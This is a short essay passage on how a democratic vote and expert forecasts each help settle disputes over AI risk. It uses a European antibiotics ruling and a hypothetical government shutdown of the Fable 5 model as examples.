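A fair vote can settle only part of a dispute over a forecast. It can't change how likely an attack is, but it can settle how much risk to accept, which experts have no special right to decide. If careful work has narrowed the probability to somewhere between 1% and 10%, a legislature can legitimately decide to guard against 10%, and the developers who lose that vote have lost a fair argument. If the evidence is compatible with any probability, the legislature has nothing to deliberate about, and even after a fair hearing it would be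 acting on a hunch. The European judges in the antibiotics case required a scientific assessment first and then a political choice.

A good forecast can't fully replace fair procedure. If the officials who shut down Fable 5 had held secret and excellent evidence that foreign spies were about to use it, the order would probably have been wise. Yet Anthropic, its customers and most of Congress could not have told it apart from an order based on a grudge. Strong evidence of an immediate danger can justify acting without a hearing, but only for as long as it takes to arrange one.
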